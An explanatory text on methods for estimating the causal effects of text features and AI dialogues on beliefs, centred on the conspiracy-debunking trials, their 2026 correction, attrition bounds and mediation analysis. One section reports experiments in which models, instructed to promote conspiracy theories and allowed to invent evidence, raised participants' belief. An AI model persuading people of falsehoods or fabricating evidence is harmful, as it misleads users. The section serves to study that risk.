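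They first divide each text into *segments*, in this case sentences. The treatment feature, W, is 1 for a sentence that contains the argument and 0 otherwise. Everything else in a sentence that affects readers' answers or the later sentences is a confounding feature.

The central assumption, *sequential separability*, is that a writer could add or remove the argument without changing the confounding features of the same sentence, though later sentences may change as a result. This implies that any value of the confounding features can occur both with and without the argument, which researchers can partly check. If sentences about the American commitment were always formal and other sentences never were, no analysis of these texts could separate the effect of the argument from the effect of formality.

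Next, the method needs a measure of the confounding features. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its *internal representation*, from which it computes each next word. Nakamura and Imai had Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, repeat every sentence exactly, and they recorded 4,096 numbers from its internal representation at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each one. They reasoned that a representation from which the model can produce the sentence must contain everything about the sentence that could influence a reader. Keeping only the last token's numbers is a common shortcut, but it may lose some of the wording.

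Adjusting for all 4,096 numbers would not work, because they also determine whether a sentence contains the argument, so sentences with the same numbers would either all contain it or all lack it. A neural network therefore learns a much shorter summary, the *deconfounder*. The summary must keep enough information that, once it and W are known, the full representation would not improve predictions of readers' answers. Several summaries may meet this condition, and Nakamura and Imai prove that they all give the same effect.

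The network works backwards through the text, first learning to predict a reader's answer from both sentences. Suppose it predicts 62 for a text if the second sentence contains the argument and 56 if it doesn't. If the intervention includes the argument there with probability one third, the expected answer is 58. A second model learns to predict this expected answer from the first sentence alone, and averaging its predictions in the same way gives the expected answer when the probabilities change in both places. Working backwards accounts for the first sentence's influence on what the second one contains.

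Errors in the network's predictions would bias the result, so the method corrects for them with weights. Kennedy's intervention shifts the probability of treatment given the whole history. Here the history includes learned summaries, so a different summary would define a different intervention. Nakamura and Imai therefore shift the probability, p, given only whether earlier sentences contained the argument. Suppose p is 0.2 and the intervention raises it to one third. A sentence that contains the argument then gets a weight of (1/3)/0.1, or 3.3, in contexts where the argument appeared 10% of the time, and (1/3)/0.4, or 0.83, in contexts where it appeared 40% of the time.

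This brings back a mild overlap requirement, which fails if the argument always or never appears in certain contexts. All the three-sentence texts contained the argument, so Nakamura and Imai dropped everyone who had read one. Although the method is designed to cope with poor overlap, they had to discard almost half of the trial, leaving 2,085 of the 4,055 respondents, all of whom had read two sentences.

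The last step is *cross-fitting*. A flexible network can memorise the answers it learned from, which would make its predictions look better than they are. Nakamura and Imai therefore divided the respondents into ten groups, trained the models on nine and applied them to the tenth, and repeated this for each group. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) also warn that researchers who discover a measure of a text in the same data they use to estimate its effect may overfit or lose identification altogether. They propose splitting the sample.

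This estimator is not *doubly robust*, unlike many others that combine predictions with weights. A doubly robust estimator still gives the right answer if only one of the two models, the prediction model or the probability model, is wrong. Kennedy explains that, for the original odds shift, the probabilities are part of the definition of the effect, so an error in them changes both the effect being estimated and the estimate.

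### How well it works, and what it found

Nakamura and Imai tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew the true value. The simulated texts had five to ten segments, the outcome ran from 25 to 75, and δ ranged from 0.5 to 2. They repeated each simulation 200 times. With 2,000 readers, the average error was at most 0.16 points, and the 95% confidence intervals were about 0.7 to 1.1 points wide and contained the true value in 89% to 95% of repetitions. With 5,000 readers, the average error was at most 0.05 points, and the intervals were about 0.4 to 0.6 points wide and contained the true value in 95% to 97% of repetitions.

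These results show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about how it performs when overlap is poor, because the simulated feature had a probability between about 38% and 62% in every segment. The simulated sentences were also lists of numbers built from known components, so the simulations could not show whether a language model's representation captures what matters to people reading real sentences.

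For the Hong Kong texts, Nakamura and Imai changed how likely the argument was, one sentence at a time. Changing this in the first sentence meaningfully shifted average support for the protesters, while changing it in the second had a much weaker effect. This agrees with older survey research, which found that the order of material affects people's answers.

The size of the difference is unclear. Nakamura and Imai plot the estimates as two curves with 95% confidence bands but give no numbers for the effects or their intervals. Each band applies to one curve, at one value of δ at a time, but the finding is about the gap between the curves, which needs its own interval. With about 2,000 people and one argument, the result is better evidence that position can matter than of how much it matters.

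The curves also go far beyond making the argument "somewhat more likely". They run from δ = 0.0001 to δ = 10,000, and at the upper end a probability of 20% becomes 99.96%. The ends of the curves therefore nearly show the effect of never or always including the argument. Researchers can estimate the effect of such a large shift with two-sentence texts, but could not do so with ten-turn conversations.

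### Steering the text and adjusting for the rest

Nakamura and Imai work with texts that others wrote, while Feldman and colleagues also generate texts, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a language model's internal state into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One of their datasets consists of public comments from Californian city council meetings, labelled as civil or uncivil. They look for features that separate the two kinds of comment, then have a model write new responses while they turn one feature up by different amounts. A good feature changes the text in proportion to how far it is turned up and keeps the text coherent. Features from the models' middle layers did best on the two criteria combined.

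Turning up one feature can still change others, so Feldman and colleagues want to adjust for the rest of the text. They face the same obstacle as Nakamura and Imai, a lack of overlap, because an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole text, predicted almost perfectly whether the target feature was strong or weak. A cruder summary would restore overlap but miss some of the confounding.

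The proposed solution is *residualisation*, which means predicting each number in the embedding from the treatment, subtracting the prediction and adjusting for what remains. The paper also proves that the resulting bias is at most twice the product of how strongly the outcome responds to other features and how far those features still differ between the groups after adjustment. If each fact in a message raises trust by 2 points and the groups still differ by half a fact, the bias is at most 2 points.

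The guarantee is weak when that remaining difference is large, and residualisation can leave it large. In the earlier example, civil messages contained three more facts on average than uncivil ones. Predicting the number of facts from civility and subtracting the prediction gives both groups an average of zero. Adjusting for the result then corrects nothing, and all 6 points of false effect remain, because the subtraction has removed the average difference needed to correct for the confounding. Feldman and colleagues also try a simpler version that drops only the direction in which the embeddings vary most. This would preserve confounding information that lies in other directions, and they consider it sufficient when steering is highly effective.

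Feldman and colleagues report much less bias with residualisation than without it, across 607,500 generated texts and many simulated outcomes. No person read the texts for this test. The test also favoured the method, because they built the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so the outcomes depended on the same quantities the method adjusts for. Nakamura and Imai's summary has the advantage here because the network learns it by predicting readers' answers, so training encourages the summary to retain the number of facts if facts persuade people.

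*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole text as the treatment, which avoids having to separate the feature from the rest of the text. A language model rewrites the text, for example to make it angrier, and the method predicts how people would have responded to the new version. The rewritten texts must resemble texts for which real responses exist. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else the rewriting changed, so feature bundling remains.

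### What a live dialogue would need

The Hong Kong texts were complete before anyone read them, so respondents' reactions could not change what they read next. Nakamura and Imai's method relies on random assignment of the whole text, and it would need several additions to estimate effects in live dialogue.

The history has to include the user's messages between the assistant's turns. Kennedy's framework can include them because it allows a patient's condition to change between treatments and influence the next one. The backward regression would then average over both what the assistant might say and the replies people gave after similar histories. The intervention changes only the probabilities of the assistant's messages, and users respond to those messages as they normally would.

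The probabilities must also depend on what the user has just said. If a researcher used Nakamura and Imai's version unchanged, the imaginary assistant would decide whether to make a factual claim based only on whether it had made one before. It would be as likely to cite a statistic in reply to "thanks, goodbye" as in reply to a request for evidence. Kennedy's version avoids this by multiplying the odds given the full history. The developer can supply the odds by randomising the feature during the conversation or by rerunning the assistant on logged histories. Either way, the researcher relies less on an estimated probability, and the method has no other safeguard if that estimate is wrong.

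If the assistant uses information that the log omits, such as a memory of earlier chats, hidden confounding remains a problem even for a stochastic intervention that changes the probabilities only slightly, as Levis, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) show in *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport*. The intervention draws each treatment afresh, so the treatment no longer depends on the hidden information. The imaginary assistant therefore differs from the real one even with δ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the range of possible answers does not shrink to a point.

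Levis and colleagues propose interventions that start from what would have happened anyway. To raise the share of messages with a claim from 20% to 33%, the assistant could keep every claim it was going to make and add a claim to one in six of its other messages. As the intended change shrinks toward zero, the assistant alters fewer messages, and the uncertainty due to hidden confounding also shrinks toward zero. Their method covers a single treatment, so it would need to be extended to many turns to apply to a conversation.

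If a user ends the chat early, that is part of the policy's effect, but if a user abandons the survey, their outcome is missing. Kim and colleagues extend the odds shift to this case by giving extra weight to those who stay, so that a person who had a 50% chance of staying counts twice. This assumes that, among people with the same recorded history, leaving is unrelated to the answers they would have given. That is doubtful if people leave because an argument annoyed them in a way that their messages don't show.

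Even with these additions, separability remains an assumption about language. When a live assistant adds a claim to a message, it may also lengthen the message or change its tone. A developer could check the estimate by building the modified assistant and randomly assigning users to it or to the original. That trial would directly measure the effect of the new response policy, including any other changes that result from adding the claims.

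## Dialogues about conspiracy theories: personal outcomes and lasting effects

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) compared two response policies in randomised trials with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Many psychologists had thought that evidence would hardly change such beliefs, because they seemed to satisfy a need for control or certainty.

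Each participant described a conspiracy theory she found credible and her evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the description in one sentence, and the participant rated her confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Costello and his co-authors excluded people who named no genuine conspiracy theory, gave a rating below 50 or thought the summary was inaccurate. These exclusions cannot bias the comparison between groups, because they depend only on answers given before the conversation.

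The software then assigned 60% of participants to the treatment and 40% to a control conversation. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's description and rating, and an instruction to argue the participant out of the belief. In the control group, it discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All conversations had three rounds, and the treatment conversations averaged 8.4 minutes. Afterwards, all participants rated their own sentences again.

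In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, with 1,553 people, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). In the first experiment, 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later, the participants who answered a follow-up survey showed no significant return to their old beliefs.

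### The 2026 correction

In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the article's data and analysis. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the article's screening rules did not match the published code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

Costello and his co-authors published corrected data in September 2026, in an update to the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The sample shrank from 774 to 748 people in the first experiment and by 13%, from 1,553 to 1,346, in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 had rated their belief before and after the conversation. The archive still reports the main conclusions, a reduction of about 20% that lasted at least two months. The authors also told *Science* that the corrected results match the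 original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the 2024 analysis, so their decimals should be given little weight.

A reanalysis by the same authors is less reassuring than new data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Spliced rows in the original dataset could not have affected those experiments.

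### What the control conversation rules out

Some of the fall in belief would have happened without any argument. Suppose a participant's confidence in her theory averages 45, but she happens to mark 55 when the study begins, which is high enough to qualify. Her next rating will probably be lower. Someone who averages 55 but happens to mark 45 never enters the study, so no corresponding rise offsets the fall. Statisticians call this effect *regression to the mean*, and it affects any group that researchers select for its extreme answers.

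In the first experiment, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. The control group's average rating of the theories they had not discussed rose by 1.64 points, but it fell by 3.32 points on the subset that each person had initially rated above the midpoint. Regression to the mean predicts this difference, since the second calculation keeps only high initial ratings. The treatment group's average on the same kind of subset fell by 9.39 points, so the effect was about 6.1 points. Without a control group, a researcher would have attributed the full 9.39 points to the conversation, overstating the effect by more than half.

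The control group's ratings of their own theories fell by only 1% in the first experiment and 3% in the second. Comparing the groups also removes the average effect of writing out one's reasons, answering the same question twice, spending several minutes with a chatbot and seeing the news that day.

The control topic must not affect the belief. For example, the medical system might not be a neutral subject for someone who thinks drug companies hide cures. Using several topics limits the damage if one turns out to be a poor choice. Costello and his co-authors found no significant differences among their three topics and combined them.

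Comparing a debunking dialogue only with an unrelated chat cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of learning that someone considers the belief false. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues therefore used two comparison groups in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study supported by the Anti-Defamation League. They recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Some talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to argue against the belief. Others discussed working from home with it, and a third group only read a statement that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy. The debunking dialogue substantially reduced belief relative to both comparison groups, so the statement alone does not explain the effect.

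The dialogue also made participants who began with unfavourable views of Jews more favourable towards them. Regression to the mean alone would raise this subgroup's ratings, so it is again important to compare these participants with similar people in the control groups.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of comparison group to study beliefs about fraud in the 2020 American election. Among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims, tailored dialogues reduced confidence in them more than an unrelated dialogue or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The strongest believers changed most, but their confidence also had the most room to fall even without treatment. The dialogues had a larger effect on them only if they changed more than equally strong believers in the control groups.

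In all these trials, treated participants can still tell which answer the assistant is arguing for, and some may lower their ratings out of politeness. Participants who chat about dogs don't face this pressure.

### An outcome in each person's own words

A standard questionnaire may omit the theory a participant cares about. Asking participants to describe the theory themselves solves this, but each then rates a different statement. One might rate "NASA faked the moon landing" and another "the government has withheld some files about the Kennedy assassination". If both ratings fall by 20 points, the two people have not necessarily changed their minds by the same amount, since the second claim is much weaker.

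Random assignment still gives a valid average effect because the model writes each statement before the software assigns the conversation, so the treatment and control groups contain similar mixes of strong and weak claims. Comparisons between groups of participants, such as age groups, are less reliable. If older participants tended to name vaguer theories, a difference between age groups could reflect the wording of their statements as much as their openness to argument.

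The summary can also include the participant's evidence. Suppose it reads "the government killed Kennedy, as the path of the bullet shows". A participant who learns that the bullet's path has an ordinary explanation may lower her rating of the summary while remaining just as sure that the government did it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested for this by leaving the participants' evidence out of the summary in one condition. In another, participants rated their belief before they elaborated on the evidence, in case elaborating had changed the first rating. The effect held in both conditions.

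Another check is to use a fixed question. In the first 2024 experiment, 303 people had named a theory that closely resembled one of the 15 on the standard list. For these people, the effect measured with the standard wording was 12.0 points. This is far from zero but smaller than the 16.8-point effect, though the two estimates differ in both the people and the wording.

Converting effects on personal statements to standard deviations (SD) does not make them comparable. Costello and his co-authors found an effect of 12.3 points, or 0.79 SD, in their second main experiment. When they repeated their experiment with a less attentive survey panel, they found an effect of 11.0 points, or 0.53 SD. The effect was about a tenth smaller in points but a third smaller in SD, because ratings varied more in the repeat.

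In November 2026 the AI Trials Observatory, by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, gave a pooled estimate of 0.45 SD over nine trials. That is well below the 1.15 SD of the first 2024 experiment, partly because the trials differed in their samples, comparison groups and scales. The pooled estimate is probably a better guide to what a new trial would find. Costello and his co-authors cite an older estimate of 0.16 SD, pooled from 273 effects of other interventions against conspiracy beliefs. Much of that work tried to build general resistance or showed arguments to people who did not necessarily believe the theory, so the difference between 0.16 and 0.45 does not measure what AI adds.

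### Measuring whether an effect lasts

To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers ask both groups the same question again later. They divide the difference between the groups at that point by the first difference to get the share of the effect that remains. For the undiscussed theories that participants had initially believed, the difference was 6.1 points immediately after the conversation and 5.3 points two months later, so about 88% remained. But the confidence interval for the later effect runs from 2.3 to 8.4 points, so even if the first effect were known exactly, the share could be anywhere from 38% to 138%.

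The evidence is more precise for the theories people had discussed. Average belief two months later differed from belief just after the conversation by 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. The initial effect was 16.8 points, so the interval is consistent with a loss of up to about a seventh of it. The width of the interval is more informative than the lack of a significant change, because in a small follow-up even the loss of half the effect could easily be nonsignificant.

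The share of an effect that lasts should be calculated from the same people at both times. Suppose the initial effect is 16 points among all participants but 20 among those who return for the follow-up, and their effect at follow-up is 15. Dividing 15 by 16 suggests that 94% of the effect remains, but those who returned kept only 75% of theirs.

Asking participants the same question repeatedly can change their answers. Participants in the first experiment rated the same sentence up to four times: before the conversation, after it, ten days later and two months later. Comparing the groups cancels this effect if each survey shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, but not if the ten-day survey reminds treated participants of the assistant's arguments, or if they repeat their last answer to seem consistent. The two-month result would then overstate how long the conversation's effect lasts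 without a survey in between. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing some participants to skip the ten-day survey.

Researchers can also ask participants about a new event, so that they cannot repeat an earlier answer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a trial that began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. Half of the participants discussed conspiracy theories about the shooting with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a quarter read a fact sheet and a quarter debated cats and dogs. The dialogue reduced belief by 0.38 SD relative to the other groups. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, treated participants were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. However, "half as likely" could mean 20% versus 40% or 2% versus 4%, which differ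 greatly in practical importance.

### Bounds for people who do not return

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but participants partly decide for themselves whether to return for a follow-up. If an assistant annoys the participants it fails to persuade and they skip the next survey, the effect will look larger and more durable among those who remain than it is in the full group.

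Suppose 100 participants talk to a debunking assistant, 100 have a control conversation, and everyone starts with a belief rating of 80. Two months later, 70 treated participants answer the follow-up, with an average rating of 60, and 80 control participants answer, with an average of 80. The apparent effect is a fall of 20 points, but any estimate for all 200 participants depends on what the researcher assumes about the later beliefs of the 30 treated and 20 control participants who didn't answer.

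| Assumption about the missing people | Treatment average | Control average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| They resemble those who answered | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| They are back at 80 | 66 | 80 | −14 |
| Treated people are at 0, control participants at 100 | 42 | 84 | −42 |
| Treated people are at 100, control participants at 0 | 72 | 64 | +8 |

The last two rows are *worst-case bounds*. They require no assumptions about why people left, so the true effect on all 200 people must lie between them, apart from sampling error. They are also very wide. On a 100-point scale, the distance between them is 100 times the sum of the two missing shares, which here is 100 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 50 points.

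The researcher can narrow the bounds if she assumes that the debunking conversation made some people leave but made nobody stay who would otherwise have left. Then 70 of the 80 control participants who answered would also have answered after the debunking conversation. The other 10 would have left, so they have no counterparts among the treatment participants who answered. She doesn't know which 10 they are, so she calculates one bound without the 10 highest control ratings and the other without the 10 lowest.

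Suppose 10 control participants score 60, another 60 score 80 and 10 score 100. Without the highest 10, the control average is 77.1, and without the lowest 10 it is 82.9. The effect is therefore a fall of 17.1 to 22.9 points. These *trimming bounds* are much narrower, but they cover only people who would answer under either condition. They also fail if some people left the control conversation because it bored them but would have stayed to argue about their theory.

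In the first 2024 experiment, 32.1% of the treatment group and 31.1% of the control group were missing after two months. Worst-case bounds would be about 63 points apart and would include zero. Trimming bounds would be narrow because the dropout rates were almost equal. Treated participants who left had started with about the same belief as those who returned. This is useful but incomplete evidence, because those who left might still have reacted differently to the conversation. Comparing their ratings immediately after the conversation with those of participants who returned would be a more direct check.

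Costello and colleagues also tried assuming that all missing participants had returned to their original beliefs, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. They put the missing share at 14%, which is close to the ten-day dropout of about 16% but less than half the dropout at two months. If the full effect persisted among the 68% who returned at two months and everyone else went back to their original beliefs, the average effect would be about 11 points. There is therefore still a substantial lasting effect under a fairly pessimistic assumption, though not the most pessimistic one.

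### Assistants that argue for conspiracy theories

The same design can test whether an assistant makes beliefs less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. The software then randomly assigned them to an assistant that argued either for or against the theory. In every experiment except the third, the instructions explicitly allowed the assistant to invent evidence.

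| Experiment and model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o with an accuracy instruction (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

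The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, also included GPT-5.2. When instructed to promote conspiracies, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to the promoting version, whereas an auditor who knew only the instruction would have predicted a rise.

Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors did not include a control group that had an unrelated conversation in these experiments, because control participants in earlier trials had barely changed. Random assignment therefore supports a causal estimate of the difference between the two groups, 25.7 points in the first experiment, but not of the separate effects, a 13.6-point increase and a 12.1-point decrease. If everyone's rating would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the assistants' effects would be a 15.6-point increase and a 10.1-point decrease. The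 experiments are strong evidence that the same model can change belief in either direction, but weaker evidence that the two effects are equal in size.

In the first experiment, the debunking and promoting groups moved by similar amounts on average, but 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% in the promoting group.

After talking to an assistant that promoted a conspiracy theory, participants read that it might have used false information and had a second conversation that rebutted its claims. This correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. Everyone in the promoting group received the correction almost immediately, so the experiments cannot show how much belief would have fallen without it or how long the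 false beliefs would have lasted. When a chatbot misleads someone at home, that person will usually get no such correction. The two-month results apply only to beliefs that an assistant weakened.

The accuracy instruction in the third experiment required the assistant always to use accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, the rise in belief from promoting a theory shrank from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while debunking remained about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of promoting conversations in which the assistant did not try to promote the theory, where belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Belief in the other 85% must have risen by an average of about 7.8 points, so the instruction also seems to have made the assistant less persuasive when it did promote the theory.

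This comparison is not randomised, because the second and third experiments recruited separate samples, with average ages of 59 and 48. The similar debunking effects make it less likely that differences between the samples explain the whole difference in results, but randomly assigning the accuracy instruction within one experiment would have been a better test.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting the conspiracy by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. Effects on private belief are therefore a poor measure of what people will say in public.

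### Why an effect needs a sign for accuracy

Standard GPT-4o moved belief by 1.03 SD when it promoted conspiracies and by 1.11 SD when it argued against them. Reporting only the size of the change would show that the assistant was almost equally persuasive in both conditions, but not that it left people worse informed when it promoted conspiracies.

A researcher can give each change in belief a sign by measuring how much closer it moves the person to the truth. If the claim is false, the correct rating is 0, so a fall from 60 to 48 is a gain of 12 points in accuracy and a rise from 60 to 72 is a loss of 12. If the claim is true, the correct rating is 100 and the signs are reversed. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the participants' claims in the 2026 experiments as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for greater accuracy. But in the 2024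 trials, about 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The ordinary analysis would have counted talking them out of it as a success, even though it would have made their beliefs less accurate.

To tell whether an assistant made users' beliefs more or less accurate, researchers have to judge its conclusion as well as its individual claims, because it can mislead by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. When the assistant promoting conspiracy theories was instructed to be accurate, only 5.9% of its checkable claims were clearly false, but belief in the theories still rose. Belief also rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations promoting the theories.

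Users' opinions of the assistant are also inconclusive. In the first two experiments, participants rated the promoting assistant's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking assistant's. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, including only conversations in which the assistant followed its instructions, overall ratings favoured the debunking assistant.

Many political opinions, such as Ana's support for a congestion charge, have no correct rating. But a researcher can ask her how much traffic fell in cities that introduced one, and check whether the conversation brought her answer closer to the recorded figure.

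## Removing one ingredient at a time: how to find out why a dialogue works

The conspiracy trials show that talking to a debunking assistant lowers belief, but not which part of the conversation is responsible. It could be the evidence the assistant supplies, its politeness, or its wordiness, or people may trust it because it is a machine. Researchers can measure a suspected cause in the transcripts and estimate how much of the effect passes through it, a method called *mediation analysis*. They can also instruct the assistant to leave something out and randomly assign some participants to that version. Costello and colleagues used both methods in *Just the Facts*.

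### Direct and indirect effects

A *mediator* is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Suppose Z is 1 for people assigned to a thorough debunking assistant and 0 for those assigned to a brief one. M is the number of factual claims the assistant makes, and Y is how far the person's belief falls. For each person, M(1) and M(0) are the numbers of claims the thorough and brief assistants would make, and Y(z, m) is how far that person's belief would fall if they talked to assistant z and it made m claims.

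| Effect | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] |
| Indirect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] |
| Direct | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] |

The indirect effect is how much people's beliefs would differ between everyone talking to the thorough assistant as it is and everyone talking to it when it makes only as many claims to each person as the brief one would have. The direct effect is the difference that remains between the two assistants when the number of claims stays the same. The two effects add up to the total effect.

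Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), because it combines one assistant with the number of claims from a conversation with the other. Researchers therefore rely on a statistical model, most simply two straight-line equations:

M = a₀ + aZ + error

Y = b₀ + c′Z + bM + error

Here a is the number of extra claims the thorough assistant makes, and b is how much further belief falls with each additional claim among people who used the same assistant. The indirect effect is a × b and the direct effect is c′.

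Random assignment of Z supports a causal reading of a and of the total effect, but not of b, because nobody randomised how many claims each person heard from a given assistant. To read b causally, researchers have to assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the belief, and that the treatment doesn't create any factor that affects both. The second assumption fails if, for example, the thorough assistant annoys some people, and their annoyance makes them leave early, hear fewer claims and resist changing their minds. Measuring annoyance would not make the simple formula valid, because annoyance is also part of the assistant's effect.

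### How curiosity can make facts look effective

Suppose half the participants are curious. They ask more questions, which draws out 20 more claims, and they are readier to change their minds whatever the assistant says. The thorough assistant makes 10 more claims than the brief one and also answers objections more directly. Only the direct answers change beliefs, and the number of claims has no effect. Each row of the table covers the same number of people, and half the people in each row heard the smaller number of claims.

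| Assistant | Participants | Claims heard | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Not curious | 5 or 15 | 2 |
| Brief | Curious | 25 or 35 | 12 |
| Thorough | Not curious | 15 or 25 | 8 |
| Thorough | Curious | 35 or 45 | 18 |

Belief falls by an average of 7 points with the brief assistant and 13 with the thorough one, so the total effect is 6 points. The thorough assistant makes 10 more claims, so a = 10. Among people with the same assistant, each additional claim is associated with a further drop of 0.4 points, so b = 0.4. The indirect effect appears to be 10 × 0.4 = 4 points. A researcher would conclude that factual claims explain two thirds of the effect, when they explain none of it.

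If she had measured curiosity, she would have seen that curious people who heard 45 claims changed no more than those who heard 35, and her estimate of b would have been zero. In a real study, education, interest in the subject and willingness to admit a mistake could also bias the estimate, and recruiting more people would make it more precise without removing the bias.

Randomisation avoids this problem. She could build a version of the thorough assistant that makes 10 fewer claims but answers objections just as directly, and randomly assign some participants to it. The two versions would get equal shares of curious people, and belief would fall by 13 points with each. This compares two response policies, so it needs no assumption about curiosity.

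### What happened when Costello and colleagues removed things

The first study in *Just the Facts* randomly assigned 1,290 American adults to eight versions of a three-round dialogue with GPT-4. The second assigned 903 people to a dialogue with GPT-5.2, a single message from it, or a chat about something else. In both studies, the standard dialogue closely followed the one in the original conspiracy trials.

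| Condition | People | Fall in belief, points (95% interval) | Difference from standard dialogue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | |
| No facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Inform only | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
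| Disclosed aim | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Debate framing | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Evidence left out of the rated statement | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Belief rated before elaborating | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| **Second study** | | | |
| Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 (12.5 to 16.7) | |
| Single message | 364 | 11.8 (9.7 to 13.8) | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
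| Unrelated chat | 203 | 1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

The differences, and all the figures for the second study, adjust for how strongly people believed at the start.

Only the instruction to avoid facts and reasoning clearly weakened the dialogue. With that instruction, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. That is about a third as much, although the interval for that share runs from 1% to 72%. Some of the 3.8-point fall would probably have happened anyway. The first study had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, but belief fell by 1.5 points in the second study's control group. Subtracting 1.5 from both figures leaves 2.3 points out of 9.4, or about a quarter of the effect. This is only a rough estimate because the control group comes from a different study.

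The inform-only assistant was told to give accurate information about the evidence, with no instruction to persuade, and it changed beliefs about as much as the standard assistant did. An assistant can therefore change beliefs substantially without being told to.

Unlike the others, the two measurement variants could have changed who stayed in the analysis. Participants had to rate their belief at 50 or above to be included, and these variants changed what they rated or when. There is little sign of this problem for the earlier rating, since people in that condition began at 82.5 on average, compared with 80.5 in the standard one.

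### What the statistical model adds

Costello and colleagues used 658 conversations from the standard, no-facts, inform-only and concise conditions for their mediation model. They had GPT-4o rate the assistant's first message in each conversation on 16 strategies, such as presenting conflicting evidence or building rapport, then condensed the ratings into five scores, measured in standard deviations.

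Among people in the same condition, belief fell 4.9 points more for each additional SD on the facts and evidence score, and 3.2 points more for each additional SD on the score for citing sources and experts. The other three scores, for rapport, storytelling, and harms and empathy, had no clear relationship with belief. The no-facts instruction lowered the evidence score by 2.28 SD. Multiplying this by the unrounded 4.85 gives an indirect effect of −11.1 points on the drop in belief, and adding the other four paths brings the total indirect effect to −16.0.

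But the instruction reduced the effect of the dialogue by only 8.1 points in this sample, so the model includes a direct effect of +7.9 points (interval −0.3 to 15.9) that offsets part of the indirect effect. Taken literally, this means the ban on facts would have made the assistant much more persuasive if it had not also changed the five strategies, which is hard to believe. The model probably exaggerates the indirect effect, partly because it extends a slope estimated within conditions to messages with far less evidence than the standard assistant normally used. This is the overlap problem again. The paper warns about this extrapolation and says that the associations do not demonstrate mediation.

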